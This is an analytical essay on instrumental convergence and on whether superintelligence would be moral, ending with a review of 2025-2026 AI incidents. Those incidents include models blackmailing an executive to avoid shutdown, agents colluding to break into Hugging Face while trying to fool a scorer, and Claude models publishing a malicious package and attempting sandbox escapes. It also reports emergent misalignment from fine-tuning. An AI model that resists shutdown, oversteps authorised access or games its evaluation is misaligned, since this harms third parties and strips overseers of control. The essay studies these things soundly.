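Bostrom argues that because some means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this inference. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even agents who do pursue power mostly want a limited amount. He wants to be paid every month, but very few people try to rule the world, and most wouldn't want to. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

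Thorstad agrees that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but he thinks the stronger claim needs more than that, since even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument needs systems that care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it to achieve their goals. He doubts that engineers would produce them, partly because language models understand morality quite well. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

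This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do. As Thorstad himself notes, misaligned systems may have incentives to deceive us about their goals.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose a machine can settle permanently into any one of five states, each with a different reward, and is switched off in one of them. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, the "off" state gets the highest reward in only a fifth of the shuffles. In the rest, the machine does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result, that for most ways of assigning rewards it is better to keep more options open. They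 conjecture that such machines would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad has three objections:

- Avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. The theorem may tell us that a machine bent on taking over would resist being turned off, but it doesn't tell us that many machines would be bent on taking over.
- If the danger comes from the number of options, engineers could replace the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never leave. By the same counting, most machines would choose Dreamland. We might answer that a clever machine would see that all these states are much alike, but then it is unclear why counting states told us anything about shutdown.
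- A machine acts on the rewards it has, and not on shuffled versions of them. To predict its behaviour, we need to know how easily its training could have given it different ones.

The third objection seems to me the most important methodologically, because it applies to any argument based on the number of possible goals that leaves out how a machine would get them.

### What random desires would lead to

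Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad questions, but finds that rather little follows from it. If Sia's desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in a one-off decision, even if one would kill everyone and the other is just dancing.

He does find three biases in her choices. Besides tending to keep her desires, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and acts that allow her more choices later. Gallow shows that the last bias differs from a desire for survival or power, because it can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play. Plans to acquire power often offer more choices too, but they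 also tend to leave more to chance, and Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger.

He also warns that a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

These results depend on how little Gallow assumes about Sia. He treats her liking for each possible world as independent of her liking for the others, so she might prefer a world with a thousand digits of pi to one with a million. The goals people give machines usually have more structure. A company wants more profit and a hospital wants fewer deaths, and extra resources generally help with both. But if we use what we know about how engineers choose goals, we also have to count the concern for people that they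 try to include. Gallow recognises that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to do it, and he thinks we need empirical work to find out what future systems will want.

Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the existing accounts don't support a dangerous kind of convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that agents would seek power, but warns that we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it the most power until we know its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence might be such an agent, so the doubts about ordinary agents may not apply to the case that people fear most.

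### Would conflict lead to destruction?

An AI might not destroy us even if its goals conflicted with ours. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine several ways humanity might survive AI, including one in which extremely powerful systems have no wish to destroy us. They doubt we can count on this, partly because they expect AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours and to find power useful.

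In *Defending Alignment* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025), Svarc replies that nation-states also plan far ahead, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but we don't conclude that they will destroy humanity. He asks how the conflict would lead to destruction, and thinks instrumental convergence is too weak to explain it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his interest. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is an AI's best way to achieve everything it cares about, even if this destroys humanity. An AI might also care about avoiding violence or deferring to people.

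Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this, and say they meant their arguments to lower our confidence in alignment, not to prove that it will fail. But they point out that states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only when each side can do the other serious harm. Humans might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They add that an AI would have stronger reasons to seek power if people treated it badly, for example by constantly destroying and replacing it with better models, or by taking the products of its work.

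The point about deterrence is a good answer to the comparison with states, but it explains only why an AI could get away with destroying us. A farmer who has nothing to fear from the hedgehogs in his garden may leave them alone, or he may build a barn where they live. Whether an AI would spare us depends on how much it cared about us and how much we were in its way, and neither side claims to know that.

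### Does the charge of equivocation succeed?

The case for danger can use one sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If intelligence is skill at achieving goals in a wide range of circumstances, a machine with enough of it could escape our control. It could also think about ethics and about whether its own goal was good. Premise 2 requires only that such thinking could leave a bad goal in place, and Müller and Cannon haven't shown that it couldn't. They do show that the two premises establish little by themselves. A superintelligence that could have any goal might have a dreadful one, but to know whether this is likely, we need to know how it would acquire its goals and whether thinking about them would improve them.

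## Would greater intelligence bring better values?

In the most ambitious version of the denial argument, a superintelligence would improve its goals by thinking about them. Working out what is right looks like a cognitive task, because it takes knowledge, imagination and consistency, and it helps to notice when you are making excuses for yourself. So a superintelligence ought to be better at it than we are, and people who expect it to do something monstrous are underrating it.

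The philosopher Leonard Dung rejects this argument in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), but he starts with some evidence for it from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population, and perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with him. But the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists from the universities in 1933, and those scientists didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose the regime. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, championed it.

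The argument needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone wants or believes.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. They favour treating humans well.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that moral truths exist, a 90% chance that a superintelligence would discover them if they do, a 50% chance that it would act on them if it discovered them, and a 70% chance that it would treat us well if it acted on them. The chance that all four premises are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone can find every premise at least as likely as not and still think the argument probably fails. Even if each premise had a 95% chance, the chance that all four are true would be only about 81%, which is not very reassuring if the other 19% includes human extinction.

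The 25% is the chance that intelligence by itself would make a machine treat us well. The overall chance that things go well also depends on whether its makers succeed in training it to treat us well, which they might do even if there were no moral truths.

### Are there moral truths, and would a machine find them?

The view that there are moral truths of this kind is called moral realism. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. These figures don't give us the probability that realism is true, but they do suggest that the premise is a serious one.

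Richard Meadows made a case for moral optimism on his blog, Deep Dish, in 2025. He had worried about superintelligence since reading Bostrom's book in about 2016, and changed his mind partly because of the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch thinks that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. He also thinks that this ability is all or nothing, so a mind that has it could in principle explain anything that has an explanation. Meadows sees no reason to exempt morality. Philosophers and religious teachers propose moral explanations, other people criticise them, and the better ones survive. He doesn't think it is a coincidence that science and technology accelerated in the same period that brought universal suffrage and the abolition of slavery. He concludes that a machine that could create explanations would converge on good moral ones, and that one more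 advanced than us would be morally superior to us.

He published the best objections in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. Lance Bush, who lectures in psychology at Cornell, asked why criticism should make everyone's moral values converge when nobody expects it to make everyone agree about the best music or share a favourite colour. Meadows admitted he wasn't very sure about moral realism, but offered an example from Deutsch. If a slave had written a bestselling book, this would not have logically disproved the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves. But it would have undermined many people's explanations of why slavery was acceptable, and might have made them question their other views about what makes a society good.

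The example shows how facts can correct a moral view that rests on a factual mistake. If someone defends slavery because he thinks slaves are incapable of anything else, a slave who writes a better book than he could is evidence against his view. But a plantation owner who already knows what his slaves could do, and just wants cheap cotton, hasn't made a mistake that the book would correct.

Even if there are moral truths, a superintelligence that had read everything written about ethics and noticed every inconsistency might not fully understand them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that a machine could be superb at planning and prediction and still lack some faculty that this understanding requires. That faculty might be the ability to feel. In one of the arguments that influenced Meadows, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette holds that goodness is a property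 of experiences, and that we know directly that pleasure is good and suffering is bad because we feel them. If she is right, a machine that felt nothing might be able to predict what we would say about suffering without knowing what we know about it, like someone born blind who has read every book about colour.

A machine might also discover moral truths too late to help us. Meadows concedes that humans, after millennia of work on morality, have still bred and killed about two trillion animals in horrendous ways since factory farming began. He wonders what an AI's equivalent of a child pulling the wings off flies would be, and whether the AI would do serious damage before its values matured.

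### Knowing what is right and doing something else

A landlord knows that the boiler in a flat he lets is leaking carbon monoxide. He knows that it could kill his tenants in their sleep, and he could explain clearly why he ought to replace it. But a new boiler costs £2,500 and he would rather spend the money on a holiday, so he leaves it.

Explaining to the landlord that he is doing wrong wouldn't help, because he already agrees. If he were more intelligent, he might understand the wrong in more detail or find a way to blame the gas company.

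The argument depends most on the premise that moral knowledge would move a superintelligence to act, because the other three premises are only about what is true and what the machine knows. All three could be true of a machine like the landlord, which would know that it ought to treat us well but would still treat us badly.

Aaronson, quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023), objects that anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent in practice can't regard education, knowledge and enlightenment as means of moral improvement. But education can still improve people who already care about others, by showing them whom they are hurting. If the landlord had cared about his tenants but hadn't known about the leak, a gas engineer's report would have been enough.

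In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers traces the disagreement to Hume and Kant. On Hume's view, a mind with any degree of intelligence and rationality could value anything. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, then an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would be "supermoral", and presumably benign.

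Chalmers lists several ways greater intelligence could fail to bring better values. A machine might be intelligent without being rational. Kant might have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, which an extremely intelligent machine could lack. And even if intelligence does affect values, it needn't make them more moral. Chalmers also notes that if Kant is right, machines would be harder to constrain, because they could reject their predecessors' values as irrational. He leans towards Hume's view, but says he can't be certain, and he doubts that it must describe every mind. Engineers can build limited systems that keep goals separate from reasoning, but it isn't obvious that all AIs will work like this, or that people do.

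Moral internalism is a more specific version of the Kantian idea. In its strong form, it says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Häggström has pointed out that if there are moral truths and a superintelligence can know them, internalism seems to guarantee that the superintelligence would be moral. In a survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists accepted internalism or leaned towards it, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. Dung adds that moral realists, who believe that there are moral truths, are more likely than others to reject internalism.

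Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements cause. An internalist would say that the landlord doesn't sincerely judge that he ought to replace the boiler. He may use the word "ought" without quite meaning it, or only be reporting what other people call wrong. His tenants are in the same danger either way. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

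An internalist could answer that such a machine would lack something people have, and so would not be superior to us at every cognitive task. But this only affects whether we call it superintelligent. A machine that beat us at everything except sincere moral judgement could still take over the world, and people would have the same reasons to fear it.

Weaker forms of internalism give even less reason to expect a more intelligent machine to act morally. On some versions, moral judgements are guaranteed to motivate only people who are psychologically normal, and a machine needn't be normal in that sense. Or a moral judgement might motivate a machine a little, but not enough to change what it does. Bostrom notes that even if beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, a desire of "sufficient, overriding strength" could still outweigh them.

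Bostrom also quotes an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive, as if attractiveness were a property of the woman that any creature would respond to. We may be making the same mistake about morality. Cruelty appals us, so we expect it to appal any mind that sees it clearly. A moral realist can reply that cruelty is wrong regardless of who observes it. Even if that is true, our horror at cruelty could be a human reaction that other minds don't share.

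How minds learn may offer a better reason for optimism. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he cites evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers may find it hard to produce a highly capable machine that has no moral sensitivity. Dung replies that engineers can already train systems to pursue almost any reward, including silly ones. Systems that learn to play video games often exploit a flaw in the scoring, for example by going round in circles to collect points. Dung leaves open whether engineers could still do this with systems that can handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. It therefore seems that experience with more capable systems could support or undermine Railton's suggestion.

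### Could a machine learn its way to good goals?

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Steve Petersen gives a more elaborate argument that doesn't start from moral truths. He tries to show that a machine might become ethical while working out what its own goal is.

He begins with the paperclip maximiser. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves a lot open. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, so flimsy that it would snap, or left with no paper to hold because the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips. If a paperclip has to have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less threatening. Programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

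It is hard to see how a machine could learn a final goal. If it revises the goal to meet some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary, and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He replies that people do seem to improve their goals. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, we think he has changed what he fundamentally values and is the better for it. Even if he always wanted to be happy and has only found a better way of getting there, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal. Petersen suggests that the standard we use is coherence. We try to make our goals, beliefs and plans fit together, and no particular goal is exempt from revision.

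Petersen argues that a coherent agent also has to treat its later selves as partners. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as most people do, except for pain on future Tuesdays. Sharon Street imagined how a similar character, Hortense, would live. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

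A program can copy itself, split or be rewritten, so it may not be clear which later programs are still itself. There may then be no real difference between a future self that carries on its goal and a descendant that does. The paperclip machine would give its descendants its own goal, and would see that its designers had given it theirs. Their intentions would therefore be at least strong evidence about what its goal was, and it could guess that they wanted paperclips for holding paper. Even if the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store, the machine would see that her goals came from somewhere too, and would find no sharp line between them and other people's. It would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

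The argument is most convincing about vague goals. A machine unsure what "paperclip" meant would have good reason to ask what people use paperclips for. The argument is less convincing when it moves from the machine's goals to its designers' intentions. A machine could accept that those intentions explain why it exists without adopting them, just as people can know that natural selection favoured reproduction and still use contraception. Coherence alone doesn't prevent cruelty either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

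Petersen acknowledges another gap in his argument. Engineers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size. A machine whose goal was to make as many of those as possible would have nothing to learn about its goal. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". The same might be true of a machine that had acquired a definite goal in training. He also notes that his argument combines several plausible claims and so is less plausible than any of them. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and concludes that we should "tread very carefully".

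Meadows is more confident that a machine would side with morality against its other goals. If an AI had built-in instincts that conflicted with its best moral explanations, he says, it could work around them or even reprogram itself, as humans do. But an AI that can reprogram itself could take either side. In *Superintelligence and ethics* (Wood, 2024), a superintelligence called Asimov learns that people are about to switch it off. It finds an instruction in its code to accept such decisions, regards it as a barbaric bug, and deletes it.

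### What if the machine were right and we suffered for it?

Even if a superintelligence discovered the moral truths and acted on them, we might not like the result, because morality may not give humans the importance we give ourselves. With the invented numbers above, there is about an 11% chance that a superintelligence would know what is right, do it, and treat us badly.

Wood imagines an anthropologist, Eve, who takes her young son to live with a remote tribe. The tribe sacrifices several children each spring, and its elders, who are sure that this is moral, tell her that this year she must offer her boy. Eve doesn't defer to them, and she may call the police to stop the sacrifices, though the elders protest passionately that they know better. A superintelligence might see us as Eve sees the elders, because it would find that we value honesty except for white lies, and conscious life except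 for the animals we eat.

Most readers will be glad that Eve called the police. A superintelligence that closed the factory farms might also be right, and few people would call that a catastrophe. But the same impartiality could have much worse results for humans. Petersen's ethical machine would take account of the goals of all creatures, and there are far more chickens than people, so human goals might be outweighed. Chalmers says that if an AI valued human existence only because it valued all conscious or intelligent life, our chances of survival would be "at best unclear". Suppose that what matters morally is the total amount of happiness, whoever has it, and that the electricity for one city could run a million contented digital minds. A machine might then have a moral reason to divert the city's electricity to them. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control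 Problem*, gives a gentler example, in which an AI concludes that the most ethical act is to release a gas that leaves humans able to feel only happiness.

Moral truths might also be quite unlike anything in our ethics. A post published by Oxford University Press (2015) speculates that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that this knowledge might lead any rational agent to abandon its earlier desires. The post warns against assuming that minds that had found the correct values would be friendly to us, since a cosmic purpose might have very little to do with people.

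On the other hand, many moral theories forbid killing innocent people even for a much greater good. If one of them is true, a superintelligence that acted on it might treat us more scrupulously than we treat each other. Someone confident of such a theory should give the last premise a probability much higher than 70%, and someone who thinks only total happiness matters should perhaps put it below 70%.

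Dung remarks that if human extinction were the morally right outcome, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be so, but we would first need to know that it was right, and our only evidence might be the machine's own claim.

### When should we defer to a better judge?

Our ordinary dealings with experts suggest that, contrary to the denial argument, someone can really accept that another mind judges better and still not defer to it.

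Suppose a man claims compensation for a back injury, and the insurance company sends its own doctor to examine him. She may be the best back specialist in the country. He can accept that she knows far more about his back than he does and still refuse to let her decide how much the company pays him, because he isn't sure whose side she is on. If the same doctor were treating him, he would probably follow her advice.

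So we defer to a good doctor because she is skilled and also because she is working for us. More fully, it is rational to let someone else decide a matter for us when:

- she is better than we are at the particular question we are asking her;
- she is trying to help us, or to do what we asked;
- we have evidence of her skill and her loyalty that doesn't depend only on her word;
- if we turn out to be wrong about her, we can find out and go to someone else before the harm is irreparable.

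We can relax some of these conditions when little is at stake or the alternative is worse. A man having a heart attack on a train accepts a doctor's help without asking to see certificates. But handing over control of the future would probably be irreversible, and we would have nowhere else to go, so we would need unusually good evidence of skill and loyalty.

We have reason to defer to doctors only on the questions they can answer better than we can. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation would probably give her two more years, much of that time in pain. But the patient may know better than the surgeon whether those years are worth having, which is not a medical question. People who want to defer to a superintelligence on everything have to assume that it would be better at such questions too. Even if it were, it might not leave us much room to live by our own answers. In *Living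 with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold say that for safety's sake we want machines to be ethically superhuman, but ask whether such machines would eventually have to police our values.

### Could we check a mind superior to ours?

We can often judge a skill we lack by its results. A patient who doesn't know how to set a broken leg can still tell whether she can walk. If a superintelligence gave us a cure for malaria, we could count the people who recovered.

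Curing malaria would show that a machine was skilled, but not that it was loyal, since a machine that wanted power would also have a reason to cure it. We rely on others to check our doctors' loyalty. Other doctors can recognise bad treatment, and courts and licensing boards can punish it. These arrangements work because the people who watch doctors are about as capable as they are, and because doctors have careers to lose. Rudnick cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says we could impose no "penalty for promise breaking" on an AI, because it could keep copies of itself in many places. Other superintelligences might keep watch for us, but Wood doubts this, and asks whether the indigenous peoples of the Americas would have been wise to rely on the European powers to keep one another in check.

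Rudnick goes further and argues that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible, because anyone who could limit what it does would have to be at least as intelligent as it is, which by definition no human is. He knows that less intelligent things sometimes control more intelligent ones. One fungus, for example, invades ants and makes them climb up and bite a leaf, where it kills them and spreads. He replies that his claim is only about superintelligences, so the ants are not a counterexample. But this leaves very little reason to believe it. A prison guard can hold a cleverer prisoner, and nothing in the definition of superintelligence rules out physical confinement. Wood makes a more cautious claim, that a lesser mind can't control one that is greater all round and has a fundamental reason not to want to be controlled. That is more plausible, but it makes our prospects depend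 on what the machine wants, which is what we were trying to find out.

Meadows has the most hopeful answer. He thinks that an AI capable of creating explanations would be the same kind of thing as us, and that "whatever it knows, it can teach us". If so, we wouldn't have to take its moral conclusions on trust, because it could give us its reasons and we could criticise them. But we would need to trust it to be honest, and a mind much better at arguing than we are could probably make a bad argument look good. One of his readers pointed out that a paperclip maximiser could also explain its actions, by saying that they help it make more paperclips. Meadows also came to accept that an extremely fast-thinking mind would have a great advantage over us. He ended slightly closer to the people he had been arguing against, and now hopes that we build very capable AI tools but don't create a successor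 species, at least for now.

We can't check a moral judgement as we would a malaria treatment, by counting recoveries. If a superintelligence told us that something we do every day is a terrible crime, we could check this only against the moral views it claimed to correct. A morally superior machine would have told a slave owner in 1800 to free his slaves, and he might well have decided that the machine was broken. We would be making his mistake if we accepted only the verdicts we already agreed with. But a machine that really was broken would also say things we found outrageous, and we would have no protection from it if we accepted everything it said.

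The denial argument therefore has some force against people who would reject a machine's moral verdict no matter what its reasons were or how much evidence they had of its good faith. It is much weaker against people who would listen to the machine's reasons but wouldn't give it power over them until they had such evidence. They could accept that the machine was far more intelligent than they were, just as the man with the injured back accepts that the company's doctor knows more about backs.

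## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

Nobody can yet observe how a superintelligence treats people, but some claims about superintelligence also apply to weaker AI systems. If intelligence brings good conduct, we would expect more capable models to generally follow people's wishes more closely. If a model can understand what people want without caring about it, we would expect some models to understand an instruction and still disobey it.

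Both predictions could come true. People who think intelligence and goals are separate expect conduct to depend on training, so they don't expect cleverer models to behave worse. A company that trains its newest model more carefully may get one that is both cleverer and better behaved. So good conduct in a new model supports the denial argument only if it came from the model's intelligence rather than its training, which is hard to tell from outside.

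Someone who expects a superintelligence to be good can also object that today's models aren't intelligent enough to tell us how one would behave. This is partly fair. Four-year-olds often hit their sisters even though they know they shouldn't, and that tells us little about how adults behave. But it does show that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee following it.

### Models that understood the rule

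In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments in which 16 models from different companies handled email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to switch it off that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. When the instructions explicitly forbade such conduct, blackmail became less common but didn't stop.

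*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harmful things of this kind. Anthropic says this willingness came from deliberate reasoning, "not from confusion or error." However, Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting, and it knew of no similar case in real use.

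A year later, AI agents broke rules they had understood and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Some tasks were impossible because the assigned weakness could not be exploited. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many of them found a way to exchange messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

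The investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. One noted that the user had authorised attacks only on the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was a legitimate part of the test.

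Ethical doubts sometimes changed what agents did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data, because that would be manipulating a person, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. But METR found that such doubts rarely limited agents' behaviour. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. We would roughly expect this if moral judgements can motivate a machine a little, but not enough to outweigh its other aims.

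A chain of thought is an incomplete record of what produces a model's actions. When researchers say an agent "knew" or "wanted" something, they are inferring it from what the agent wrote and did, and they may be wrong. But these agents could tell what the user had authorised, and most of them acted against it.

### What were the agents after?

Mostly, they wanted to pass the test. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, counting every motive that an agent expressed:

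| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the AI systems they used for analysis were often unreliable.

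The attack was also based on a mistaken belief. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they thought a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its answers in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have had full marks by submitting the answers they had.

Pinker could fairly call this stupid, since the agents were wrong about how OpenAI would mark the test. But they weren't wrong about whether OpenAI wanted them to break into another company. Agents who knew how the test would be marked might have left Hugging Face alone, but only because they could have cheated without breaking into it.

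The incident is also relevant to instrumental convergence. Nobody gave these agents the goal of collecting credentials or gaining control of other people's computers. They pursued both because they expected this to help with a test score. But METR didn't find them seeking power for its own sake, and they lost interest in Hugging Face when it yielded nothing useful about the scorer. They sought far less power than Thorstad says the case for catastrophe requires.

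Agents also volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs or make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. One with a large budget left hesitated, then wrote that its own prospects might be near zero anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This fits both Pinker's view that a machine need not fear death as animals do and Bostrom's view that staying in operation matters to a machine only as a means to its goals.

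### Reasoning towards a convenient conclusion

In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In July 2026 Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was part of a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn that interpretation. It now thinks the models pursued their tasks recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, tending to explain away evidence that would have made them stop.

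In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that none of this was real. Anthropic then restarted it from various points in the transcript, after editing the evidence about whether the internet was real. Clearer signs that it was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

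Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to say that the systems were real. So the model seems to have been able to recognise a real system, but did so less readily when this would have interfered with its task. People do this too, for example when someone who needs to sell a car decides that the engine noise is probably nothing.

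This gives some reason to doubt that a more intelligent mind would reason its way to better values. Reasoning can also produce excuses, and a more intelligent mind may produce more convincing ones. When Anthropic later ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's excuses convinced the monitor too.

The other two cases that Anthropic has studied closely look more like misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack as soon as it discovered the mistake.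 Better information helped in these cases, as Pinker and Mitchell would expect. But in most reruns the research model carried on attacking, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

### Changing the conduct and not the ability

The cases so far don't show why the models behaved as they did. It would help to train one model in two ways and see whether its conduct changes while its intelligence stays about the same.

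In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's GPT-4o, a finished model, and trained it further on examples of code with security holes that the code's author didn't mention to the user. This kind of further training is called fine-tuning. The examples were all code, but when the researchers asked the model general questions afterward, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security.

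Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They found that activity inside a model before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. How the narrow training changes a model apparently depends partly on what the model learned earlier.

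These results count against the idea that a model's knowledge of ethics determines its conduct, since a little training on code changed that conduct. They also give some support to the view that knowledge and values develop together. The effects of training on a narrow kind of wrongdoing spread to unrelated matters, as if the model had learned to connect different kinds of wrongdoing, and the effects of training on good conduct might spread in the same way. Anthropic has some evidence that they do. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning in scenarios that the company had kept out of training, and the problem had been declining in its models before anyone there was tracking it closely.

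Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. It made the technical steps easy so that the result would depend on a model's willingness to attack rather than its skill. None of the eight production models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, attacked. But Anthropic had also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in flawed environments that rewarded cheating, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the variant was less intelligent than the ordinary model.

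### Do larger models have more definite values?

Several of the philosophical arguments assume that a machine has goals stable enough to protect. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have such goals. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were coherent. For example, a model that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should also prefer *a* to *c*. If the choices are coherent enough, researchers can describe them with a utility function.

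Larger models had more coherent preferences, and the paper argues that these are value systems, not just biases repeated from training. If that is right, more capable models are becoming more like the agents in Häggström's and Bostrom's arguments. But coherent preferences need not be good, and the models' choices sometimes put AIs above humans.

*Utility Engineering* also reports that the preferences of different models become more alike as the models get larger. This is weak evidence that intelligent minds converge on moral truth, because the models learned from much the same text and could agree even if that text is wrong. The models were also choosing between outcomes in a questionnaire, which is different from acting on those choices.

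### Do more capable models behave better?

Anthropic gave eight of its models two tests based on recent incidents. One was a security exercise that a model couldn't complete without going out of bounds, and Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The other used ordinary programming tasks, and Anthropic counted attempts to escape the sandbox, the closed environment where the model was supposed to work. The table lists the models roughly from older to newer.

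| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
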